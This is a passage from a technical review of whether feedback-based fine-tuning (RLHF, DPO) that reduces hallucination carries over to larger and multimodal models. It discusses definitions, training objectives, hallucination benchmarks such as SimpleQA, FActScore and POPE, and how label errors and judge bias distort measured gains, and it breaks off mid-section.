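# Whether fine-tuning on feedback to reduce hallucination carries over to larger and multimodal models

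## Hallucination, fine-tuning on feedback, and what "carrying over" means

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its training determines which tokens are probable at each point, and the text is fluent whether or not it is true. A model hallucinates when it presents as fact a statement that is false or that has no support in the input or in reliable sources. Feedback-based fine-tuning is one family of methods for reducing hallucination. People or automated checks judge a trained model's answers, and developers train the model further on those judgements to make true answers more probable and false ones less probable.

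Much of the published work on fine-tuning on feedback to reduce hallucination uses models with roughly one to fourteen billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Other models are far larger. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) cites 405 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 and 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Many models are also multimodal, meaning they take images, video or sound as well as text. Whether a gain on a small text model carries over to larger or multimodal models depends partly on what "hallucination", "feedback" and "carries over" mean.

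### False about the world, or unsupported by the image

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. These are errors about the world, so checking them requires an outside record.

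A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image contradicts or does not show. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example, in which the image contains a cat and the model outputs "there is a dog". *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts such errors by whether the model gets wrong the object itself, an attribute such as its colour or number, or a relation between objects. Leaving an object out is also a failure, but research on object hallucination mostly excludes it.

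One answer can contain both errors. Given a photograph of the Eiffel Tower above an empty lawn, a model might output that the tower dates from 1925 and that a crowd has gathered beneath it. The date is factually wrong, since the tower opened in 1889, and the crowd isn't in the picture. Feedback on text questions could plausibly reduce errors about dates, but it is much less clear that it would reduce errors about what a picture shows.

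Whether an output counts as a hallucination also depends on the reference used to check it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of an input that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a response that dates it to 1998. The response is right about the world but unfaithful to the input. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by requiring a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, which is the part of that world the model can see; and a conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. A claim that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts counts as unknown, so this definition is narrower than the common one, which also covers unsupported statements.

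The older labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are less helpful because papers use them differently. In work on summaries, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source text cannot confirm. For Kalai and colleagues, it is one that contradicts the training data or external reality. Some recent definitions for image models combine several references. *HalluScope* (2026), for example, counts conflicts with the image, the accompanying text and world knowledge. A single rate based on such a definition can fall because the model makes fewer errors about dates, even if it makes as many errors about crowds as before. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% is measuring and whether the gain would transfer to another context, which cannot be answered unless the claim states its reference.

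### From pretrained model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of building an assistant, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text and picks up most of its facts. Hallucination also starts at this stage. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the rate of false statements after pretraining should be at least about the share of those facts that occur only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, we should expect false statements about at least a fifth of them. Feedback on a few thousand answers cannot supply all the missing birthdays, but it can make the model more likely to output what it did learn or to abstain, that is, to decline or output "I don't know".

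In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts $x$ with good answers $y$ and minimize the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$, called the policy, produces $y$ in reply to $x$. This trains the model to imitate the good answers by raising their probability, but it doesn't directly lower the probability of fluent wrong answers. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for training on comparisons.

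*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model produces two answers to each prompt, and a person marks the better one. A separate reward model learns from these preference pairs to give any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half and large positive numbers coming close to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

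The last stage is reinforcement learning against the reward model. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The subtracted term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate.

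None of these steps involves checking whether an answer is true. Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Australia, in which a labeller may prefer a confident, well-written sentence naming Sydney to the single word "Canberra". Training on that preference makes the model more likely to give the false answer. Feedback therefore reduces hallucination only to the extent that the judgements favour true answers.

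### Human and automated feedback

Annotators can give feedback by correcting an answer instead of choosing between two. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that annotators often could not agree on how to rank long image descriptions, since each had merits and mistakes. They therefore asked annotators to rewrite the false segments, pairing each original text with its corrected version. The dataset contains about 1,400 corrected answers, which average about 64 words and 2.65 corrections each.

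Automated feedback replaces the human annotator with a program. This may be a classifier trained to spot errors, or a judge model, which is a language model used to assess whether an answer is true or which of two answers is better. Chaduvula and colleagues, for instance, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to mark each answer in their data as factual or hallucinated. Srivastava and Aggarwal list the advantages of automated feedback as lower cost, far greater volume, and more consistent verdicts than those of people, who tire and interpret instructions differently.

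The drawback of using a judge model is the kind of error it makes. Srivastava and Aggarwal model human mistakes as random noise, which averages out as the data grow, and a judge model's mistakes as a systematic bias, for example towards long or confident answers. More data do not remove this bias, and training then pushes the policy towards the favoured answers. This contrast somewhat understates human bias, since a shared human taste for confident answers, as in the Sydney example, is also systematic.

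### Direct preference optimization

Strictly speaking, RLHF is one branch of a larger group of methods, but Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people use the name loosely for several of them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which also belongs to this group, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as the predominant choice for image models.

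Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective as RLHF. Its best solution gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt the extra term cancels. The policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model, and the loss to minimize is

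$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The fraction with $y_w$ divides the preferred answer's probability under the current policy by its probability under the reference model. Its logarithm is zero when training starts and positive once the answer has become more probable. The fraction with $y_l$ does the same for the rejected answer. The difference between the two logarithms is the margin by which training has shifted the policy towards the preferred answer. The factor $\beta$ scales that margin, so with a smaller $\beta$ the policy has to move further from the reference model before the loss levels off. The function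 $\sigma$ converts the scaled margin into the probability of the labeller's choice, the negative logarithm penalizes a low probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs.

Each training step pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down. The step is weighted more heavily when the policy still orders the pair wrongly, and the weight shrinks as the margin between the answers grows. The loss depends only on this margin, so it also falls when both answers become less probable and the rejected one drops faster. A model can therefore become less likely to state a falsehood without becoming more likely to state the correct answer. For image models, the probabilities are conditioned on the image as well as the prompt, and some methods add image-specific terms to the loss.

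### On-policy and off-policy data

DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so it matters where the answers came from. Answers are on-policy if the model being trained produced them, and off-policy if they came from another model or from people. Work on image models often applies a looser test. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small threshold, and *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) uses the same definition.

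Both works explain why a model trained with DPO learns little from an off-policy preferred answer. Any particular paragraph is improbable, even one the model has just produced. Suppose the model's own answers have probabilities around $10^{-15}$ and an expert's answer has $10^{-40}$. A few training steps raise the expert's answer to $10^{-30}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected answer unchanged, the weight on the pair drops from 0.5 to about 0.09, because the expert's answer has become ten billion times more probable. Yet it is still $10^{15}$ times less probable than the model's usual answers, so the model will never produce it in practice. Yang and colleagues conclude that strictly off-policy answers can never be learned. That holds in the limit of zero probability, but a language model gives every text some probability, so for real data the difficulty is a matter of degree.

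The way in which researchers build the pairs decides which side has the problem. Yang and colleagues distinguish three constructions:

- A program plants errors in a correct answer, and the spoiled copy becomes the rejected one. The planted errors are not those that the model tends to make.
- The model answers, and a person or a stronger model corrects the mistakes. The rejected answer is on-policy, but the corrected one may be too improbable to learn from.
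- The model produces both answers and a judge picks the one with fewer errors. Both are on-policy, but an error that they share goes uncorrected.

For rejected answers, *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) argues that the model's own dominant errors keep most of their probability after off-policy training. For preferred answers, Yang and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They first run supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers, which makes those answers on-policy, and then use the resulting model as the reference for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended a similar step when the model that produced the pairs is unavailable.

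### How an image model is built

Most image models that researchers can inspect have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical features, a connector converts those features into input for the language model, and the language model generates the answer. (Bai and colleagues also describe models such as Fuyu-8B, which have no separate encoder and feed patches of the image in almost directly.) A visual hallucination can arise in the encoder or in the language model. If the features capture a cat but the language model's habits override them, feedback on the answers can in principle correct those habits. *ReactBench* (2026) attributes this kind of error to a dominant language model paired with a weaker encoder. If the encoder has lost a detail, such as the digits on a distant sign, training the language model cannot recover it and can at most teach the model to hedge or abstain.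 The effect of feedback therefore depends heavily on which parts developers train. Song and colleagues updated all parameters and found that DPO also changed the encoder, producing stronger and more localized visual features than supervised fine-tuning did. They tested image classification, segmentation and general visual questions, so their results show that feedback can change the encoder, but not how much this reduces hallucination.

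### Three senses of transfer

"Carrying over" can mean recipe transfer, data transfer or cross-modal transfer, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Recipe transfer means that the whole procedure also works when rerun on another model, with new answers from that model, new judgements and new training. To confirm this for larger models, investigators would need to train models of several sizes in the same way and find that the hallucination rate (the share of answers or claims that are false) falls by a similar fraction in each. The fraction matters because larger models may start from a lower rate. A fall from 40% to 20% and one from 10% to 5% both halve the rate. The claim would be refuted if the relative reduction shrank towards zero as models grew, or if a control model trained on ordinary preference pairs without truth labels improved just as much. Investigators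 also have to check that the trained model has not simply stopped answering.

Data transfer means that pairs collected once also work on a different model. This would avoid the need to collect new judgements, but pairs that are on-policy for one model are generally off-policy for another, which is a reason to expect them to help less. Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the same 45,000 pairs, and compared each with its untrained version and with standard DPO. This design can show that borrowed pairs help, but measuring how much benefit is lost by borrowing them would also require training the same models on pairs from their own answers. Data transfer would be fully confirmed if both kinds of pairs produced equal gains, and refuted if a model's own pairs produced a clear gain and the borrowed pairs produced none.

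Cross-modal transfer means that a behaviour trained on text alone appears on questions about images. One can test for it by training the language part of an image model on text-only feedback, then comparing its visual hallucinations with those of the same model without that training. Transfer is confirmed if the trained model makes fewer statements that the image contradicts and about as many correct ones. If it makes fewer false statements about the world but just as many about the picture, the behaviour has not transferred. Bai and colleagues caution against assuming that findings on text models carry over to image models, because the errors are of a different kind. However, if text feedback mainly taught the model to abstain when uncertain, that habit might also appear on image questions, because both tasks use the same language model. If it mainly taught the model to rely on stored facts,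 it could do nothing for image questions, or even strengthen the language habits that override the picture.

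## How a reduction in hallucination is measured

A claim that training cut hallucination by 60% is based on error rates measured before and after training. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of questions, attempted answers, single claims or objects named in a description, depending on the benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule). The same training can therefore look very effective on one benchmark and only modestly effective on another, as happened with RLHF-V on tests for image models.

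### Short questions with one right answer

Short factual answers are the easiest to check. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. One annotator wrote each question and its reference answer, a second annotator answered it independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. At least one of four answers from OpenAI models also had to be wrong, so the set is deliberately hard. A language model then compares each tested answer with the reference and gives one of three grades:

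- Correct answers contain the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- Incorrect answers contradict the reference answer, even if they hedge.
- "Not attempted" covers the rest, such as "I don't know" or an incomplete answer without a contradiction.

With $c$ correct answers and $m$ attempts on $n$ questions, the two basic shares are $c/n$ (overall correct) and $c/m$ (correct given attempted). Their harmonic mean, the F-score, works out as

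$$F = \frac{2c}{n+m}.$$

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator of the F-score, $F$, and an attempt with probability $p$ of being right adds $2p$ to the numerator on average. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 40% can raise its expected score with any guess that has a better than one-in-five chance of being right, so its F-score can rise even as it gives more false answers. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that guessing can raise the F-score and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

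Researchers still use the three grades in 2026, but their definitions vary. *Cortex* (2026) grades an incomplete answer as incorrect, whereas Wei and colleagues grade it as not attempted if it doesn't contradict the reference answer. Two papers that both report "SimpleQA errors" may therefore be counting slightly different things.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. There is a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, the two main scores are

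$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The denominator of this hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. A third set, FACTS Parametric, is part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). It has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia, and its makers keep half of them private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

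### Three denominators

Suppose a small model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 50 wrong, and abstains on 10. After training on feedback, it gets 38 right, gets 20 wrong, and abstains on 42. A larger model without that training gets 70 right, gets 25 wrong, and abstains on 5. These invented numbers give three different hallucination rates.

| Errors as a share of | Small model, before | Small model, after | Relative reduction | Larger model, untrained |
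|---|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 50.0% | 20.0% | 60% | 25.0% |
| attempted questions | 55.6% | 34.5% | 38% | 26.3% |
| questions not answered correctly | 83.3% | 32.3% | 61% | 83.3% |

The same training reduces the hallucination rate by 60% when errors are divided by all questions, and by 38% when they are divided by attempted questions. Errors fell by 30, abstentions rose by 32 and correct answers fell by 2, so the model mostly replaced false answers with abstentions and learned no new facts overall. The rate per attempted question shows this best, since more than a third of the answers the trained model still gives are false.

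In the last row, the larger model has the same rate as the untrained small one, although it makes half as many errors. It answers more questions correctly, so only 30 remain on which it could abstain, and it guesses on 25 of them. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. This helps show whether training changed that behavior, but it is a poor way to compare how often users of two different models will read something false.

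Real results show the same effect. Jackson and colleagues count Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, among the more reliable ones because its hallucination rate is only 26%. It answered 16% of all questions correctly, which means it answered about 22% wrongly. Of the answers that the grader marked as fully right or wrong, about 58% were wrong. All of these rates follow from the counts of correct, wrong and abstained answers, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need if a paper reports those counts.

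### Scoring that rewards guessing

Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, treats a false answer and an abstention the same. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason hallucination survives training. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers select data, methods and finished models partly by such scores. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

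Their remedy is to put a penalty for errors into the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold that the prompt states. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect to earn

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

by answering. This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only above the stated threshold. A threshold of 0.5 makes an error cost 1 point, 0.75 makes it cost 3, and 0.9 makes it cost 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, which does not fit its own formula.) With $t=0$ the rule becomes ordinary accuracy.

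In the example above, if the penalty for an error is $L$ points, the small model scores $40-50L$ before training and $38-20L$ after. Training improves the score once $L$ is above 1/15, which corresponds to a threshold of about 6%. The trained model therefore scores higher than the untrained one under almost any penalty, even though its plain accuracy is lower. The larger model scores $70-25L$, and the trained small model beats it only when the penalty is more than 6.4 points. At that penalty both score far below zero, so a model that abstained on every question would beat them.

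*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), the successor to the 2025 paper, tests the argument on SimpleQA. The experimenters added a safeguard to four commercial models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard lowered accuracy in all four. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is weaker support because it used a different procedure, in which the model could not abstain and instead picked the better of its two answers.

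The same work shows how much an error rate depends on the instructions. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave false answers to 20.8% of SimpleQA questions under the standard prompt and to 76.7% when told always to guess. Under the standard prompt, the older o4-mini gave false answers to 76.8% and was more accurate than GPT-5-mini (20.6% against 16.0%), but GPT-5-mini was more accurate when both had to guess. Comparisons of a model before and after training therefore have to use the same prompt, since a change of wording can change the error rate more than most training does.

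A test that states a confidence threshold, as the proposed rule requires, measures how well a model follows a scoring rule. The model may behave differently in ordinary use, where people rarely state a threshold. The *Nature* article acknowledges this. The right penalty also varies with the stakes, and Kalai and colleagues accept that any fixed set of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary. They reply that stating the threshold at least shows every model what the test rewards. If the threshold is hidden, the penalty the tester chose can determine whether a model that often declines to answer ranks above one that usually answers.

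A penalty for errors can also give a good score to a model that rarely answers. Jackson and colleagues use a penalty of one point, and they note that a model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would score 0 and rank fourth of 36. The lowest attempt rate among real models was 42%. In the *Nature* experiment, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so each would have scored higher by never answering. A penalty score is therefore hard to interpret without the share of correct answers.

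The causal argument has a further gap, because the experiment shows only which version of a model would score best under each scoring rule. It does not show that developers would train differently if benchmarks changed, or how much of today's hallucination comes from scoring rather than missing knowledge. The argument does bear on model size, since a small model can also abstain and will lose points for doing so under plain accuracy. In their summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues list as misconceptions the beliefs that hallucination is inevitable and that only larger models can avoid it.

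### Long answers

A biography or a medical explanation contains dozens of claims, some true and some false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and check every one against a knowledge source. For an answer $y$ with the list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}.$$

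A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all prompts to which it responds. Min and colleagues scored biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. Based on human annotation, the early OpenAI model InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

The average score leaves out abstentions, which accounts for about half of the gap between ChatGPT and InstructGPT. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT 0.5%. If abstentions counted as zero, ChatGPT would score 50.0% and InstructGPT 42.3%, and the gap would shrink from 15.8 points to 7.7. FActScore also measures precision but not recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes. A model can therefore raise its score by writing two safe sentences in place of ten informative ones. Min and colleagues found that facts late in an answer are less accurate than those at the start, so shorter answers tend to score better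 even if the model has learned nothing.

Later measures also split answers into facts and check each one. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, divides all supported facts by all generated facts. As worded, this pools the facts across answers, so long answers count for more. If a model writes one answer with 10 facts, all true, and another with 40 facts, 20 of them true, the average per answer is 75% and the pooled share is 60%. SAFE, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, checks facts with a search engine and adds a recall term, which rises until the answer contains a chosen number $K$ of supported facts. VeriScore, also from 2024, first discards unverifiable statements, such as opinions.

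A stricter measure is the share of answers with any error. It suits cases where one false dose or date spoils the whole answer, but it depends heavily on length. If each of $n$ claims is false with probability $e$, independently of the others, the share of answers with at least one false claim is $1-(1-e)^n$. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each. At that length, an error rate of 10% per claim puts an error in 97% of answers, and a rate of 5% puts one in 83%, so halving the error rate per claim lowers this measure by only 14%. At 2% per claim, 51% of 35-claim answers contain an error, and cutting the answers to 17 claims lowers this to 29%. The figures for real answers would differ because errors cluster, as one false claim often leads to another.

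### Descriptions and questions about images

CHAIR, a measure from 2018, applies the same two ways of counting to image captions. A program matches the words of a caption against 80 classes of object that annotators have marked in photographs from the COCO dataset. The two scores are

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

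One measure is the share of named objects that are absent from the picture, and another is the share of captions that name at least one absent object. If a caption names a dog, a bench, a ball and an umbrella and the picture has no umbrella, it scores 25% on the first and 100% on the second. Object HalBench computes the same ratios for detailed descriptions and uses a language model to pick out the objects. Neither measure counts errors such as a wrong colour, a wrong relation between objects or a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower, and a model can lower both scores by describing less.

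POPE avoids the problem of length by using yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?". *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) describes the usual version as 500 COCO images with three "yes" and three "no" questions each. The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects for the "no" questions are chosen. The random version uses randomly chosen objects, the popular version uses the most frequent objects in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear together with the objects in the image. A model that relies on which objects usually appear together will answer "yes" when asked about a fork in an image that shows a plate but no fork.

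The main score on POPE, a hallucination benchmark, is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). F1 therefore combines hallucinations, which are false "yes" answers, with omissions, which are false "no" answers. In Neuhaus and Hein's results for 17 open-weight models, InternVL2.5-26B came first with an average F1 of 90.1% and PaliGemma-3B came last with 85.7%. But InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered "yes" to 14.4% of the questions about absent objects, more than four times PaliGemma-3B's rate of 3.1%. The false-yes rate is thus the better measure of hallucination, but recall is also needed to check that the model hasn't simply begun answering "no".

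MMHal-Bench consists of 96 open questions about images. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6 by comparing it with a human-written answer and a list of what the image contains. A rating below 3 counts as a hallucination. GPT-4 isn't given the image itself, so it may penalize a true detail that the list leaves out. With only 96 questions, a single answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

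HallusionBench tests whether a model relies on the image or on memory. It has 1,129 questions on 346 images, many of which come in two versions, such as a real chart and a copy edited to show different values. One of its scores gives credit only if the model answers the same question correctly for both versions. A model that recalls the real figures answers correctly for the original but not for the edited copy, so it gets no credit. HallusionBench therefore addresses more directly than POPE whether text training strengthens language habits that override the image.

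### Wrong labels and biased judges

All of these measures assume that the reference answers and the judge are right. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and the judge marked 56 of the answers wrong. On reading these 56, they found that the judge had made a mistake on 15 and the annotator on 13. The other 28 came from faults in the questions, such as ambiguous wording or conflicting sources, which puts the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. When they read 300 of the judge's verdicts, they disagreed with two.

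*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. Most of the cuts were for reasons such as near-duplication (119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities). However, when 1,218 questions remained, checks for conflicting sources removed another 145, or 12%, which is four times Wei and colleagues' estimate. Part of the difference is probably because Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. Selecting for difficulty in this way tends to collect questions with faulty reference answers, because good models tend to be marked wrong on them.

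Grading rules also affect the score. SimpleQA's original instructions required numbers to match the reference to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues replaced this with an acceptable range for each question, which raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. They also graded answers ten times each to find those the grader judged inconsistently, and hedges and soft refusals were among the main cases. This makes the effect of feedback harder to measure, because a model that has learned to be cautious gives more of these answers.

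POPE has much worse labels. Neuhaus and Hein had two annotators re-examine its images. Of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous. For questions labeled "no", the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. On the unambiguous questions, a viewer who made no mistakes would score an F1 of only about 93% against the original labels. After the correction, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth. On the random version of POPE, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models, because the original labels had wrongly listed many of the same objects that the models wrongly reported.

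Researchers still use POPE, but correcting its labels can change how a result should be interpreted. *SpecLook* (2026), a method for choosing where in an image a model should look, reports 234 wrong POPE answers that its system gave after a single view. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. Because the system stops after one view only when it seems reliable, label errors probably account for a smaller share of all wrong answers. On POPE's adversarial version, the correction increased the method's advantage over a rival from 1.3 points to 1.6 or 1.8, so label errors can also hide part of a gain.

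A judge's errors distort the measurement more when the same judge labelled the training data. Suppose a model gives 50 false answers in 100, and the judge catches 40 but accepts the other 10 because they sound authoritative. Training on the judge's verdicts halves the errors it catches, from 40 to 20, but also rewards the authoritative style, so the errors it misses grow from 10 to 15. Measured by the judge, false answers have fallen by 50%, but the true number has fallen from 50 to 35, or 30%. Testing with a different judge would help, provided it doesn't miss the same errors, and people can check a sample of the verdicts.

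The strongest model is not always the best judge. Jackson and colleagues compared four candidate judges with human grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively light model, over GPT-5. For long answers, Min and colleagues' automatic checker came within 2% of the human FActScore. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel in an average, so individual verdicts can be less reliable than this figure suggests. The mistakes do not cancel in the same way when each verdict is used as a training label.

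### Comparing models of different size and modality

Larger models often start with fewer errors, so the relative reduction in hallucination rate is the fairer test of whether a fine-tuning method carries over. The absolute reduction measures how many fewer false answers users receive. Halving a 40% rate prevents 20 false answers per 100 questions, while halving a 10% rate prevents five.

Faulty labels distort the relative reduction in errors, and they distort it more for better models. Suppose that 3% of correct answers are counted as errors because the reference is wrong. A true fall from 40% to 20% is then measured as a fall from 41.8% to 22.4%, a reduction of 46%. A true fall from 10% to 5% is measured as a fall from 12.7% to 7.9%, a reduction of 38%, and a true fall from 4% to 2% as a reduction of only 28%. The training halved the errors in all three cases, but it would appear to work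 less well on stronger models. The problem is worst on saturated tests, where most models already score near the top, because much of the remaining measured error is label error.

Question selection affects the starting rates too. Annotators wrote SimpleQA questions that were meant to make GPT-4 models answer wrongly, and FACTS Parametric filtered its questions with a group of open-weight models. Models used in the filtering, and their close relatives, start with inflated error rates compared with other models. The mix of subjects also changes the starting rate. ChatGPT's FActScore dropped from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so a test with more obscure people leaves more errors for training to remove.

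Transfer from text to images is harder to measure when the benchmarks accept different answers. SimpleQA has a grade for abstaining, but POPE expects "yes" or "no". If training on text taught a model to abstain when unsure, its errors on SimpleQA could fall while its POPE score stayed the same, even if the model had become just as cautious about images. Detecting that kind of transfer requires an image test that accepts "I can't tell" and counts it separately from errors.

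## Small text models: where the error labels come from and what training gains

Published relative reductions in hallucination range from 2% to more than 70% for text models with about four to eight billion parameters. The results vary partly because the error labels, the judgements that mark one answer as truer than another, come from different sources. They also vary because a trained model can lower its error rate by recalling more facts correctly, making fewer claims, or abstaining more often. Comparing the counts of correct claims, false claims and abstentions before and after training usually shows which of these happened.

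### Human preferences

The oldest labels are people's choices between two answers, which RLHF uses for training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, applied RLHF to Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two early chat models built on Meta's Llama. Their benchmark has 8,770 questions from biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. GPT-4 split each response into factual statements and marked them true, false or unknown, and only the false ones counted as hallucinations. Its judgments matched human annotation in 91.5% to 94.7% of cases, depending on the domain. Li and colleagues concluded that RLHF reduces hallucination, but that the effect depends on the domain.

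Results for Llama-2-Chat 7B, which Meta trained on human preferences, show the same dependence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the same base model after supervised fine-tuning alone. In biographies, 22.6% of the chat model's claims were wrong, against 31.3% of the supervised model's. In medical answers the rates were 38.1% and 37.3%, so human preferences brought no gain. Even in biographies, the chat model made almost as many false claims (6.3 per answer against 6.5). Its error rate was lower because it also made more correct claims, 21 per biography against 13. The comparison is rough, since Meta's training differed in many ways besides the preference labels. Still, people can mark an answer down for an error only if they notice it, and they probably notice fewer errors in medical answers.

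### Claims checked against Wikipedia

Tian and colleagues replaced the human choice with an automated check of truth. Their method, factuality tuning, has four steps:

1. A 7B model writes several answers to each prompt. The training prompts asked for biographies of 288 well-known people, with ten answers each, and put 900 questions about 150 medical conditions, with six answers each.
2. GPT-3.5 splits every answer into atomic claims.
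3. A small Llama model trained for fact-checking compares each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article. The answer's score is the share of its claims that the article supports.
4. Any two answers to the same prompt form a preference pair, in which the higher score wins. After supervised fine-tuning on all the answers, DPO trains the model on the pairs.

Ten answers give 45 pairs and six give 15, so each of the two tasks yields about 13,000 pairs, minus ties, without human labelling. Tian and colleagues say Llama-1 7B wrote the answers. If it also wrote those used in their Llama-2 experiments, those results are also a case of data transfer, though between closely related models.

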